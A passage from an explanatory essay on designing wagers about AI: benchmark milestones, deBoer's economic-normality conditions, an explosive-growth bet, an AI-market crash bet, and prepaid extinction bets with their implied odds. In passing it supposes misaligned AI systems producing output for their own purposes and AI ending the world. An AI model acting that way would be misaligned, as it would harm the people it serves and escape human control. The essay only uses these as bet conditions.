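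The bettors must also decide whether unreleased models count. As a reader pointed out in discussion of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Someone at the company could have known that a milestone had been reached while both bettors thought it was years off. Ana and Ben should probably count unreleased models, since a model can do damage without being released. But they should start the window on the day the result is published, because otherwise it could close before they learn of the result.

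Someone also has to publish the result, preferably someone who doesn't benefit from it. For the Tesla item, Barnett and Besiroglu required a document from Tesla itself, so if the company had kept its figures private, the software could have met the standard without counting towards the bet. A dispute about the dishwashing robot would have gone by email to the first author of the paper or video that described it. Under both rules, developers assess their own products. An outside tester is better, though it may run out of money or stop testing.

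A milestone needs a fallback because developers often stop reporting scores on a test that no longer distinguishes between models or that they no longer trust. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A bet that depended on OpenAI's next score on either could have been left unresolved. Caplan's rule for replacing faulty exams is a good model because it specifies the substitute in advance and sets a point at which the bet is void. Ana and Ben could name a second laboratory as the first fallback and let the adjudicator commission a test for up to $5,000 as the next. The bet would be void if neither produced a result by the backstop date.

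### Whether the milestone bears on the harm

A milestone can include all of these clauses and still have little to do with the harm. Two questions usually show whether the milestone and the harm are closely related. Could a system that passed the milestone, and had no other unusual ability, cause the harm? Could a system cause the harm without passing the milestone?

The dishwashing robot does badly on both. One reader of the 2022 offer objected that an AI might become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. Barnett and Besiroglu were disputing a post whose writer, after retracting it, said that only the MMLU and APPS items seemed likely in the future he had been imagining, although he knew less about the mathematics ones. So most of the list didn't test his view. Barnett chose benchmarks because he thought people with very different ideas about how AI would develop could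 all accept them. That made the bet easier to agree on but less informative about danger.

His own forecasts show that a benchmark and a harm can be many years apart. Within about two years, he moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047, which still left 22 years between the two.

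The milestone in a bet on a particular harm only has to measure the ability that the harm requires. A system can break into a power grid, for example, without being generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks doesn't establish general intelligence, because a system can do well on familiar tasks and fail when conditions change. This is a good reason not to define AGI by a benchmark, but it matters less for a bet on a particular harm.

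A reader of Caplan's blog made a similar complaint about exams, saying that what AI does in school overlaps very little with the skills people need at work. An A in labour economics is therefore a weak trigger for a bet on unemployment. METR's horizon is more relevant, at least for programmers, because its tasks resemble some of their work, but few jobs consist only of tasks with a clear score at the end. The Turing test measures something close to the ability a fraudster needs to impersonate a victim's relative by text message, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI could cause blackouts.

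Marcus and Brundage's list would make a poor trigger for a bet on office jobs, even though it includes legal briefs and computer code. AI can't complete eight items on the list without at least one prize-calibre achievement. It could put most paralegals and junior programmers out of work without producing anything of that calibre, such as a great novel, and the bet's countdown would not have started.

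Bettors can check whether a milestone is relevant to a harm by comparing their forecasts of the harm with and without it. If Ana puts the chance of a blackout at 10% if an AI has broken into the simulated networks and 1% if none has, the milestone matters to her forecast. If she puts it at 3% whether or not an AI has written an Oscar-calibre screenplay, using the screenplay as a trigger only sets the bet's start date, which bettors could do more simply by picking one.

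## Using economic statistics as the test

Bettors don't need a capability milestone if they bet on AI's economic effects. If AI puts most paralegals out of work, employment figures should show it, whether or not any system can write a great novel. Government agencies publish these figures on a schedule, anyone can look them up, and two people with a $1,000 bet can't influence them.

Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet based on economic measures in February 2026. He wrote that such measures are "more-or-less objective", whereas terms such as AGI have no scientific definition and let people change the standard later. The economist Arnold Kling quotes his reasons in *AI and the Economy*.

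### What the figures leave out

The unemployment rate measures the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job, but not why. In the comments under Remmelt and Marcus' *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a post about a different bet, one reader offered to pay $10,000 if US unemployment averaged more than 8% over the twelve months of 2027, and to collect $5,000 if it didn't. Another, who expected AI to raise unemployment, was willing to take the bet at a fifth of the size. But US unemployment averaged more than 8% in every year from 2009 to 2012 and in 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI.

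A higher threshold makes the cause clearer. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will push unemployment above 8% and a 20% chance that an ordinary recession will. Ignoring the chance that both do, AI would be responsible for a third of her wins. If the threshold were 18% unemployment, she might think there is a 3% chance that AI will push it that high and a 0.5% chance that anything else will. AI would then be responsible for about 86% of her wins, but her chance of winning would fall from 30% to 3.5%.

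Economic figures are also a poor guide to whether people are worse off. A clerk who loses her job to software and finds another at half the pay still counts as employed. Someone who retires happily on shares in an AI company and someone who gives up looking for work after 200 rejections both count as having left the labour force. GDP, the value of everything a country produces, can rise while most people get none of the increase.

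### DeBoer's 17 conditions

DeBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces his terms. He wins only if all 17 of these conditions are true on 14 February 2029:

| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Labour market | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force; no "BLS occupational category" down by half or more |
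| Output | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
| Prices and markets | S&P 500 share index between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation averaging between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | Median profit margin in the Fortune 500 between 2% and 35%; five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
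| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45%; real median wage in computer and mathematical jobs down by at most 60%; graduates' median earnings at least 30% above those of people who finished only high school |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, 1 is one person having everything) below 0.60; top 1% with under 35% of income; top 0.1% with under 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

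Several conditions have both an upper and a lower limit, because deBoer was betting against extreme change in either direction. Alexander would win if share prices quadrupled and everyone got rich, so the bet is about disruption more than harm.

Most of the limits are very wide by historical standards. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933, so only the Depression exceeded deBoer's 18%. Output fell by roughly a quarter between 1929 and 1933, which would have been within his limits. Share prices fell by about 57% between 2007 and 2009, just within his limit, and by about 86% between 1929 and 1932, which would have exceeded it. The upper limit on growth, 35% in three years, is about 10.5% a year. The United States has grown that fast only while recovering from the Depression and while mobilising for the Second World War.

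A Manifold trader complained that an economy just inside these limits would still be unprecedented. DeBoer would win his bet on a normal economy even with 17% unemployment and output up by 30%. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer answered the complaint about unemployment by pointing out that the rate had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to set thresholds that such a catastrophe wouldn't cross. Excluding disasters that AI didn't cause would have required someone to decide what caused them, and he chose statistics to avoid that kind of argument.

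The productivity limit is among the tighter ones. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reports productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. Three more years at that pace would total 8.3%, well below the 20% limit. But productivity is output divided by hours worked, and the agencies revise both. In early 2026, revised figures lowered American job growth for 2025 by about 403,000, which raised measured productivity without any increase in output. DeBoer's terms don't specify whether the first figure or a later one counts.

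They also don't allow for the time it takes to publish a figure. The unemployment rate for January 2029 should be out by 14 February, but the Census Bureau normally publishes each year's income figures the following September. On the day of settlement, the latest official Gini coefficient would describe 2027. The bettors could wait for the 2028 figures or use the 2027 ones, and they should choose before they know which would help them.

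### The clause about occupational categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts American jobs into 23 major groups, such as "healthcare support", and divides these into more than 800 detailed occupations. DeBoer loses the bet if the number of jobs in any "occupational category" falls by at least half. If "category" means a major group, millions of jobs would usually have to disappear to trigger this clause, but if it means a detailed occupation, it would be enough for one small trade to lose half its jobs.

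Traders on Manifold disagreed about what deBoer meant by "category." One assumed it meant the major groups. Another replied that the bureau's manual uses the word for the narrower kind, and pointed out that one detailed occupation, interpreters and translators, was already very vulnerable to AI. Kling had the same worry about a tiny subcategory falling from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's shortform*, a forecaster sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

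A hypothetical example shows how much the reading matters. If each category independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of halving within three years, the chance that at least one would halve would be about 2% with 23 categories and about 55% with 800. The real gap is probably larger, because small occupations are more volatile than large groups.

A job category can also shrink because the bureau redefines it. One trader mentioned that the bureau had once projected 23% growth in healthcare support jobs over ten years, and that the actual figure was 88%. Some of that growth came from a revision that moved personal care aides into the group from another one, which became much smaller on paper even though the aides kept their jobs. The next revision of the classification is planned for 2028, just before deBoer's bet would be settled.

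As the clause is written, deBoer could lose $5,000 because of what happened to some tens of thousands of translators, even if the rest of the economy was as normal as he had predicted. The clause could easily be repaired by covering only detailed occupations that had at least a million jobs in February 2026, and counting workers under the classification in use on that date.

### From 17 prices to one

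On 23 February 2026, traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions. A companion market, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, covers each condition separately. In April, traders there put the condition about occupational categories at 71%, the productivity limit at 78%, and the other fifteen between 85% and 92%.

If the conditions were independent, the chance that all of them held would be the product of the 17 prices, which is about 8%. Even if they aren't independent, the chance can't exceed 71%, the price of the least likely condition. The 61% is much closer to that ceiling than to the product, so traders evidently expect the conditions to hold or fail together. A wave of automation large enough to push unemployment past 18% would probably also break the limits on white-collar jobs and inequality. If nothing like that happens, almost all of the conditions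 should hold.

Each condition's probability has to be conditional on the earlier ones, as with the links of a harm forecast. If the clause about occupational categories comes first, its price of 71% leaves the other 16 conditions with a combined probability of 0.61 ÷ 0.71, or 86%. That averages about 99% per condition, given that the earlier ones held. So a single condition's price of about 90% mostly reflects the chance of a general upheaval, and multiplying the prices counts that chance repeatedly.

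Taken at face value, the prices also show how much the loose clause lowers deBoer's chance of winning. He has a 39% chance of losing, including a 29% chance that a category loses half its jobs, whether or not he also fails on other conditions. Without the clause, his chance of winning would be between 61% and 78%.

These figures are rough. The joint price is about two months older than the separate ones, and Manifold's traders use play money. A trader who is certain that the Gini coefficient will stay below 0.60 can buy at 92% and earn less than 9% over nearly three years. Few people will bother to make that trade, so the separate prices for the conditions most likely to hold are probably too low.

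### Three years or ten

Alexander didn't accept the three-year version. In a reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he wrote that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that AGI might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview that February, deBoer considered this a *motte-and-bailey*, which means making an extravagant claim and retreating to a more modest one when challenged.

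DeBoer had good reason to choose three years. That same week, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Three years is at least twice as long, and 18% unemployment would be a modest result if most office work had been automated. Predictions like Suleyman's can affect what students study and where companies invest now. If nobody can check them until 2036, the people who make them, some of whom run companies that sell AI, can benefit from the attention for years.

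But Alexander hadn't made Suleyman's prediction. He had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, which may be why deBoer chose him. Astral Codex Ten quotes him saying at the time that he saw only about a 20% chance of things going that fast. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI doesn't automate more than half of jobs until the late 2030s, so even a 2036 deadline is early for him. Offering a later date was consistent with what he had already said. DeBoer's complaint seems a fair criticism of people like Suleyman, and he might have learned more by offering them the bet.

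DeBoer also appears to have offered even odds, which made agreement harder because Alexander should accept them only if he thinks disruption within three years is more likely than not. Someone who thought the chance was 20% would be right to refuse, even though a 20% chance of disruption is alarming.

Changing only the date to 2036 wouldn't have worked either, because deBoer had chosen his limits for a three-year bet. Over ten years, GDP would pass the 35% limit if it grew by just over 3% a year. The S&P 500 rose by more than 225% in the ten years to the end of 2025, and deBoer would lose the bet if the next decade were equally good. A ten-year version needs new limits, or limits on each three-year period within it.

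Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, leaving aside the clause about occupational categories, but expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six or eight years. If Kling is right, deBoer could win the bet in 2029 and still be wrong about AI.

### The growth bet of August 2026

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used X to propose a bet about explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which five people agreed on over the next two days. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on explosive growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000. The totals of $60,000 for and $240,000 against imply a 20% probability of explosive growth.

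The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter Q up to the end of 2033:

real US GDP per person in Q ≥ 1.15 × the highest quarterly figure up to and including Q − 4

Here Q − 4 is the same quarter a year earlier. At its normal 2% a year, the country would take about seven years to grow 15%, and it has grown that much in a single year only in the early 1940s. The agreement mentions AI in its title but not in its criterion. The bettors can leave out the cause because hardly anything else could raise output per person that far above its peak in a year. A bet on a 15% *fall* would have more need to specify the cause, since a war, a pandemic or a banking crisis could also produce one.

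The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from a recession. If output per person falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later, it has grown by 17.6% in that year but is only back where it started, so the fast-growth side doesn't win until it reaches 115. After the worst of the Depression, output grew by about 36% between 1933 and 1936, which only brought it back to roughly its 1929 level. The rule can also exclude some real growth. If AI took output from 85 to 112 in a year, the fast-growth side still wouldn't win, even though output had grown by 32%.

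Another clause counts only human beings in the population. The United States has about 340 million people. If its statisticians also counted 340 million AI systems as residents, a doubling of output would leave output per head unchanged, and MacAskill's side would lose even though the boom they predicted was happening. The clause prevents this, but output per person still doesn't measure welfare. If a disaster killed half the population and automated factories kept production at 80% of its earlier peak, output per survivor would be 60% higher and MacAskill's side would win.

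The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the figures, estimates each quarter three times over about three months and revises the numbers again in later years. The bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, with one exception. If a release shows growth of between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties use the third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. Some invented cases show how these rules combine:

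| Quarter | First estimate | Third estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2030 | 15.8% | 14.9% | Fast-growth side wins at the first estimate and keeps the win |
| Spring 2030 | 15.2% | 14.9% | Bet continues |
| Spring 2030 | 14.7% | 15.1% | Fast-growth side wins at the third estimate |
| Last quarter of 2033 | 14.2% | 15.1% | Other side wins at the first estimate |

In the first case, the fast-growth side wins even though growth turned out to be below 15%, and in the last it loses even though growth was above 15%. Both results are a little unfair, but the bettors know in advance when the result becomes final. The half-point margin is probably enough for ordinary revisions. But in an economy growing by 15% a year, the first estimates could be much less reliable, because statisticians would be measuring products and companies that hadn't existed when they designed their surveys.

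If the BEA stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides the result. The parties have indexed the payments to consumer prices, so inflation between 2026 and 2034 won't reduce the real value of the winnings.

### A bet on feast or famine

Official figures may also miss some of what AI produces. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that allows for this. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did.

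Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, it is plausible that real world output was at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The implied probability that Karnofsky wins is 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%.

Combining the two outcomes lets Karnofsky bet on a large change without choosing its direction. Suppose he gives a fourfold increase a 15% chance and a halving 10%. Each is below 17%, so he should refuse a separate bet on either at these odds, but together they make 25%, so he should accept the combined bet. However, a win for him won't by itself show whether AI was good or bad for people. The criteria don't mention a cause, so he could win without AI being involved, for example if a nuclear war halved world output.

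A fourfold increase over 20 years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, closer to recent experience, output would rise by about 80%. Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period. His terms and Moll's also require different kinds of boom. Growth of 8% a year for 20 years would win Karnofsky his bet without producing the 15% year that MacAskill needs. One year of 15% growth followed by a return to normal would be enough for MacAskill to win, but not Karnofsky.

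The lower threshold misses some terrible outcomes. Low-income countries have hundreds of millions of people but produce less than 1% of world output at market prices, so a disaster confined to them could kill most of their population and barely affect the total. A 40% fall in world output would be far worse than the Depression, and Karnofsky would still lose the bet if nothing else happened by 2044.

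The bet counts output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If autonomous AI systems built large amounts of machinery in space, Caplan would try to include it even if no person bought or used it. Karnofsky also had in mind misaligned AI systems producing things for their own purposes, without attacking people or making them richer. Counting such output makes sense for a bet on whether AI will transform production, but it leaves almost no connection between output and human welfare, so a "feast" could occur without making anyone better off.

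It also loses the main advantage of an official statistic, that both sides can look up the answer. Nobody publishes a price for machinery that AI systems build in space and never sell, so Caplan, who judges the bet, would have to invent one. He needs to find only that a fourfold increase is plausible, which helps Karnofsky in a doubtful case. Under Moll and MacAskill's terms, MacAskill would lose if AI created huge value that the BEA didn't record, but the result would be clear to both sides.

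### A crash that revenue might not show

The bet between Remmelt and Marcus, two users of the Effective Altruism Forum who give only their first names in the post, is about AI companies instead of the whole economy. (Marcus is a trader and forecaster, not the AI sceptic Gary Marcus.) In 2025 Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, an implied probability of about 17%. Remmelt wins if at least two of these three things happen:

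- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

Remmelt expected a crash by 2029 because he thought AI companies were spending too much on data centres to sell products that were becoming interchangeable. But he thought the crash would most plausibly come from investors, and that customers might largely keep paying for their subscriptions. Marcus also expected customers to keep paying, so the bettors agreed about the most likely result on two of the three tests.

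They had tried to find a measure of investment. Remmelt suggested a steep drop in venture capital deals for AI companies, but Marcus wanted to avoid anything that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could drive. They considered the size of OpenAI's or Anthropic's next funding round, but a company might raise a small extra sum for ordinary reasons. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to, much as homeowners hold on to their houses when prices fall. Revenue avoided these problems, and Remmelt accepted it partly because he had asked for long odds.

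Annual revenue is also a weak test for a crash because it responds slowly. A company that earned $1 billion a month through October 2026 and nothing afterwards would still report $10 billion for the year. The crash would have to come early in the year, or be almost total, to bring OpenAI's annual revenue below $1.6 billion.

Remmelt first put his chance of winning at about a quarter, which made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average. As AI companies' revenues grew, he found it hard to imagine so many customers leaving and lowered his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250. He kept to the bet anyway, which runs until the end of 2026.

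If Remmelt loses, the result will be weak evidence about whether investors will lose confidence by 2029, which was the part he believed most strongly. A bet on the capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which they publish every quarter, would have been closer to what he and Marcus disagreed about. He could have bet that their combined spending would fall by at least 40% from one year to the next before 2030. Amazon's spending on warehouses would distort the figure a little, and a general recession could also bring it down, so Marcus might have wanted better odds.

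## Setting odds and payment, including for extinction

Anyone who bets on economic growth or AI companies' revenue can expect to be around to collect, but nobody will be left to pay or collect on a bet on extinction if it happens. If Ana stakes $200 with Ben on AI killing everyone before 2030, she can only lose money, and Ben could offer her a million to one without risking any. She should refuse at any odds, however sure she is of extinction, so an onlooker can't infer what she believes from her refusal.

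### Paying the pessimist first

A *prepaid bet* gets around this by reversing the order of payment. The optimist pays at once, and the pessimist repays the money with a premium if the catastrophe doesn't come. A post at Econlib (2012) called such a contract "uninsurance", because it pays out when disaster doesn't happen. The post suggested that anyone confident of disaster could sell these policies up to the value of everything they owned, if they could convince buyers that they would repay.

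The best-known example dates from January 2017, when Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, if AI that doesn't share human goals hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. The world counts as ended if no biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", even if some survive in mine shafts. Caplan also wins if somebody in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. If Caplan dies, his heirs can claim the money, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200.

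Vasco Grilo adapted these terms in 2024 for a bet with Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

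In April 2026 Colbourn made a similar bet with Caplan. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

| Bet | Years until repayment | Optimist's break-even probability | Real interest the pessimist pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, January 2017 | 13.0 | 6% | 5.5% a year |
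| Grilo–Colbourn, mid-2024 | 3.7 | 40% | 21% a year |
| Caplan–Colbourn, April 2026 | 3.7 | 40% | 21% a year |

### What the terms imply

The break-even column comes from comparing the bet with an investment. Let r be the yearly return, after inflation, that the optimist could earn elsewhere, and T the number of years until repayment. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to (1 + r)^T. A dollar put into the bet returns $2 unless doom comes first, which has probability p. The two are equal when 2(1 − p) = (1 + r)^T, so the break-even probability is:

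p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

The table uses r = 5%, roughly the average return on global shares since 1900. At that rate, a dollar grows to $1.88 over 13 years, which gives p = 6%, and to $1.20 over 3.7 years, which gives p = 40%. Without interest, p would be 50% in both cases, as in an ordinary bet at even odds. The pessimist's interest rate is the rate at which money doubles in T years, 2^(1/T) − 1.

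In the 2017 bet, a 6% chance that Yudkowsky would forget, refuse or be unable to pay was therefore enough to cancel Caplan's expected profit, even with no risk from AI. A reader of the original announcement thought that what mattered most was whether the two men or their estates would bother to settle. The shorter bets leave room for much more risk. Grilo calculated before signing that he needed a 60% chance of repayment, and he expected to receive about 90% of what he was owed.

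The formula works well for ordinary default but less well for extinction. It assumes that the optimist's money would have been useful to him even if the world ended, which is true if he would have spent it beforehand. But if Caplan would have left his $100 in an index fund until 2030, extinction would have wiped out the fund as well as the debt. If he survives, the bet pays more than the fund as long as the fund doesn't double, so his probability of extinction makes no difference to the choice. Caplan saw it this way himself, calling it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

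Years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed that people who expected a late apocalypse should pay gold every year to people who expected an early one, and get back twice as much once the earlier date had passed. Robin Hanson replied that such bets would only reveal interest rates, and Yudkowsky added a note accepting this. So Caplan's willingness to prepay shows that he doesn't expect to find a better investment, but not whether he gives doom a 0.1% or 30% chance.

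### Whether it is only a loan

A pessimist who wants money now should likewise compare the bet with ordinary loans and choose the cheapest, since no loan has to be repaid after extinction. In the comments on Caplan's original post, Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. Yudkowsky's terms, at 5.5% above inflation, were about as good as an ordinary loan, but Colbourn's, at 21%, were much worse than most borrowers could get from a bank.

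Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, which would have turned €10,000 into a debt of about €14,200 by January 2028, instead of the €20,000 plus inflation he would owe under the bet. But he would have had to put up more cryptocurrency than he borrowed, and the lender could have seized this collateral if its price fell. He also expected his own investments to more than double by then if the world survived. Borrowing at the bet's 21% rate would then be profitable even with no chance of doom, so his accepting the bet doesn't prove that he put the chance above 40%.

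Yudkowsky objected to Colbourn's offers on different grounds. A pessimist who sets aside $200 to be sure of repaying has locked up $200 to receive $100, and would have more to spend without the bet. If he doesn't set it aside, the optimist has reason to worry about being repaid. A pessimist can avoid this problem by repaying out of future earnings. One suggestion was to make the money due a year after the deadline, so that he could spend everything beforehand and have a year to earn it back. Colbourn's answer was that he thought the world had about a 50% chance of surviving, so he planned to keep about half his assets for the long term anyway.

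In a prepaid bet, the person predicting doom receives the money at signing. Critics also say that the last months before doom are a poor time to enjoy extra money, but that would matter only for a loan taken out near the end. Colbourn wanted the money for prevention anyway, and thought that €10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much at the end of 2027. If he is right, he could come out ahead by his own standards even if he had to repay in full.

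The risk of default is harder to deal with because it rises as the pessimist's belief gets stronger. Someone who becomes surer that the world will end has less reason to keep savings or protect a reputation. If Yudkowsky grew more worried between 2017 and 2030 and everyone survived, Caplan would have been right but would be less likely to be repaid. Colbourn rejects the idea that a pessimist should feel free to default. He says the danger from AI arose because people damaged shared trust for short-term gain.

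Publicity explains these bets better than profit does. Sumner conceded that two prominent people might just want to put their predictions on record. Colbourn says his main motive is to show how seriously he takes the risk and to persuade others to do the same. One forum user thought this slightly harmful, because observers can no longer treat a bet as a sign of what somebody expects if people accept losing bets to advertise a cause. Yudkowsky's motives had even less to do with profit. He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars each, on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He asked Caplan to bet on humanity's survival to take advantage of that streak, and warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily express a strong opinion.

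### Whether pessimists should borrow heavily

When he announced the 2026 bet, Caplan said that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He argued that they obviously would if they took their view seriously.

Whether someone who fears extinction should take such a loan depends on how likely they think extinction is before the loan falls due. A dollar borrowed for ten years at 8% above inflation becomes a debt of $2.16. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance in that time should expect to repay $1.73 on average, so the loan makes sense only if a dollar now is worth a lot more to them than a dollar later. A 20% chance of extinction is enough reason to change careers or join a protest, but not enough by itself to borrow on these terms.

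Even much gloomier people have less reason to borrow than Caplan suggests, because each extra dollar adds less enjoyment than the last. Suppose Ana earns and spends $50,000 a year, and each doubling of her spending improves her life by the same amount. She can borrow on Colbourn's terms, spend the money this year and repay double out of a single later year's income. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of doom before then, she does best to borrow nothing, and at 80% she does best to borrow $12,500. She would borrow more if she could spread the repayments over several years or find a cheaper loan, but still not without limit, because there is a one-in-five chance that she will have to repay.

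Caplan's argument is stronger against people who can borrow at ordinary rates and say that doom is 90% likely within a few years. If they neither borrow nor spend their savings, they should be able to explain why. Their retirement savings are probably a better test than their debts, since anyone can stop paying into a pension without finding a lender.

Colbourn comes close to being the person Caplan had never met. By the spring of 2024, he had been offering bets of up to $250,000 for nearly a year, promising to repay double after five years, and was prepared to sell a rental house to do so. He had found one taker, for about $30. He said he had tried to interest Caplan without success, but two years later Caplan bet him $250. Colbourn wanted the money for campaigning rather than enjoyment, but the limit on his borrowing was a shortage of lenders.

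### When the winner is still alive

If AI causes a harm that most people survive, an ordinary bet can still pay the winner, but the money may be worth more or less to her by then. Grilo faced this problem with an offer he made in January 2025 in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. If Metaculus' question about superintelligent AI resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, he would pay $10,000 the following month. If it didn't, the other person would pay him $10,000 in January 2029. Both amounts were in January 2025 dollars. The Metaculus question requires an AI that can do any task as well as the best humans could in 2021, or can learn to do so within a week.

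Grilo wrote that for the bet to favour neither side, the other person's median date for superintelligence would have to be the end of 2028, and payment would have to be equally likely whoever won. A donated dollar would also have to do as much good whoever won, since Grilo planned to donate his winnings and assumed the other person would do the same.

A reader called Vojta thought the second condition failed badly. Many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to kill them, so they would expect to die if they won the $10,000 and to survive only if they lost the bet. Grilo replied that a later date could make up for this. Suppose somebody thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by the new date and that Grilo would pay in 80% of those cases, while they would certainly pay him if they lost. Their expected gain is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 8% of the stake, or $800.

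More generally, let q be the chance of superintelligence by the deadline and s the chance that the winner gets paid if it arrives. The bet is worth taking only when qs is greater than 1 − q, or:

q > 1 / (1 + s)

With s at 80%, q must be above 56%. With s at 10%, q must be above 91%, and few people are that sure of any date. Grilo agreed that no date would work for someone pessimistic enough about being paid. Vojta suggested prepaying instead. Grilo would hand over $10,000 at once, and if Vojta lost and survived, Vojta would return it with a premium in January 2029. A premium of $10,000 would match Grilo's stakes, but Vojta would start to consider the bet only if the premium fell to about $5,000. Over four years, those premiums come to 19% and 11% interest a year.

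Another reader disputed the condition about donations. He argued that by the time Metaculus recognised a superintelligence, people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety, so money would do less good. Grilo answered that donors should spread their spending so that a dollar does equal good in every year, and that people could still donate afterwards. But if most donors don't plan for superintelligence, a worried donor is right to discount the winnings. If she thinks the winnings would do only a quarter as much good, s effectively falls from 80% to 20%, and she needs to be 83% confident instead of 56%.

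With harms other than extinction, the winnings are worth more, and the odds a person accepts reflect her finances as well as her forecast. A translator who bets that half of all translation jobs will disappear collects when she is most likely to need the money. She might reasonably accept odds that imply a 20% chance even if she thinks the chance is only 15%, just as people insure their houses at a small expected loss. Someone who bets on an AI boom should want better odds, because she would probably be richer when she won.

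Another flaw in the offer was that the person betting on superintelligence would have to pay if Metaculus closed before 2029, because its question would never resolve. Grilo was willing to cancel the bet if the site changed its criteria. A clause that also voided the bet if the question disappeared would fix this flaw.

### Making repayment more likely

Inflation is the easiest risk to remove. All three prepaid bets adjust the repayment for consumer prices, as does the 2026 growth bet. Caplan and Yudkowsky also agreed to choose another index, or ask a third party, if the official one was abandoned or became unreliable. Grilo and Colbourn's bet adjusts a debt in euros for American prices, which is slightly odd. Bettors could tie the debt to a share index instead, which would compensate the optimist for the investment returns he gave up. But if AI made share prices quadruple, the pessimist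 would owe four times as much.

Paying a charity makes the risk of not being repaid easier to accept, though it doesn't guarantee repayment. Grilo already gave away several thousand euros a year, so his €10,000 felt like a large donation, and he found it easier to justify to his family. He also thought Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more likely to repay.

*Escrow*, in which a third party holds the money until the bet is settled, works well for ordinary bets like Ana and Ben's. In a prepaid bet, it defeats the purpose, because the pessimist needs to be able to spend the money. A house is better collateral because the owner can keep living in it or renting it out. Colbourn offered one, but was told that the agreement probably couldn't be enforced. He also offered his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the money at stake. Such a pledge has some value when the person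 will still have to face the same community in 2028, but a stranger would find it hard to judge how much.

Instalments let the optimist find out early whether the pessimist will pay. In March 2025 another forum user gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. Colbourn promised to repay the donor $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. The interest is still roughly 20% a year, but the donor has less at risk after the first payment.

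### Settling a long bet early

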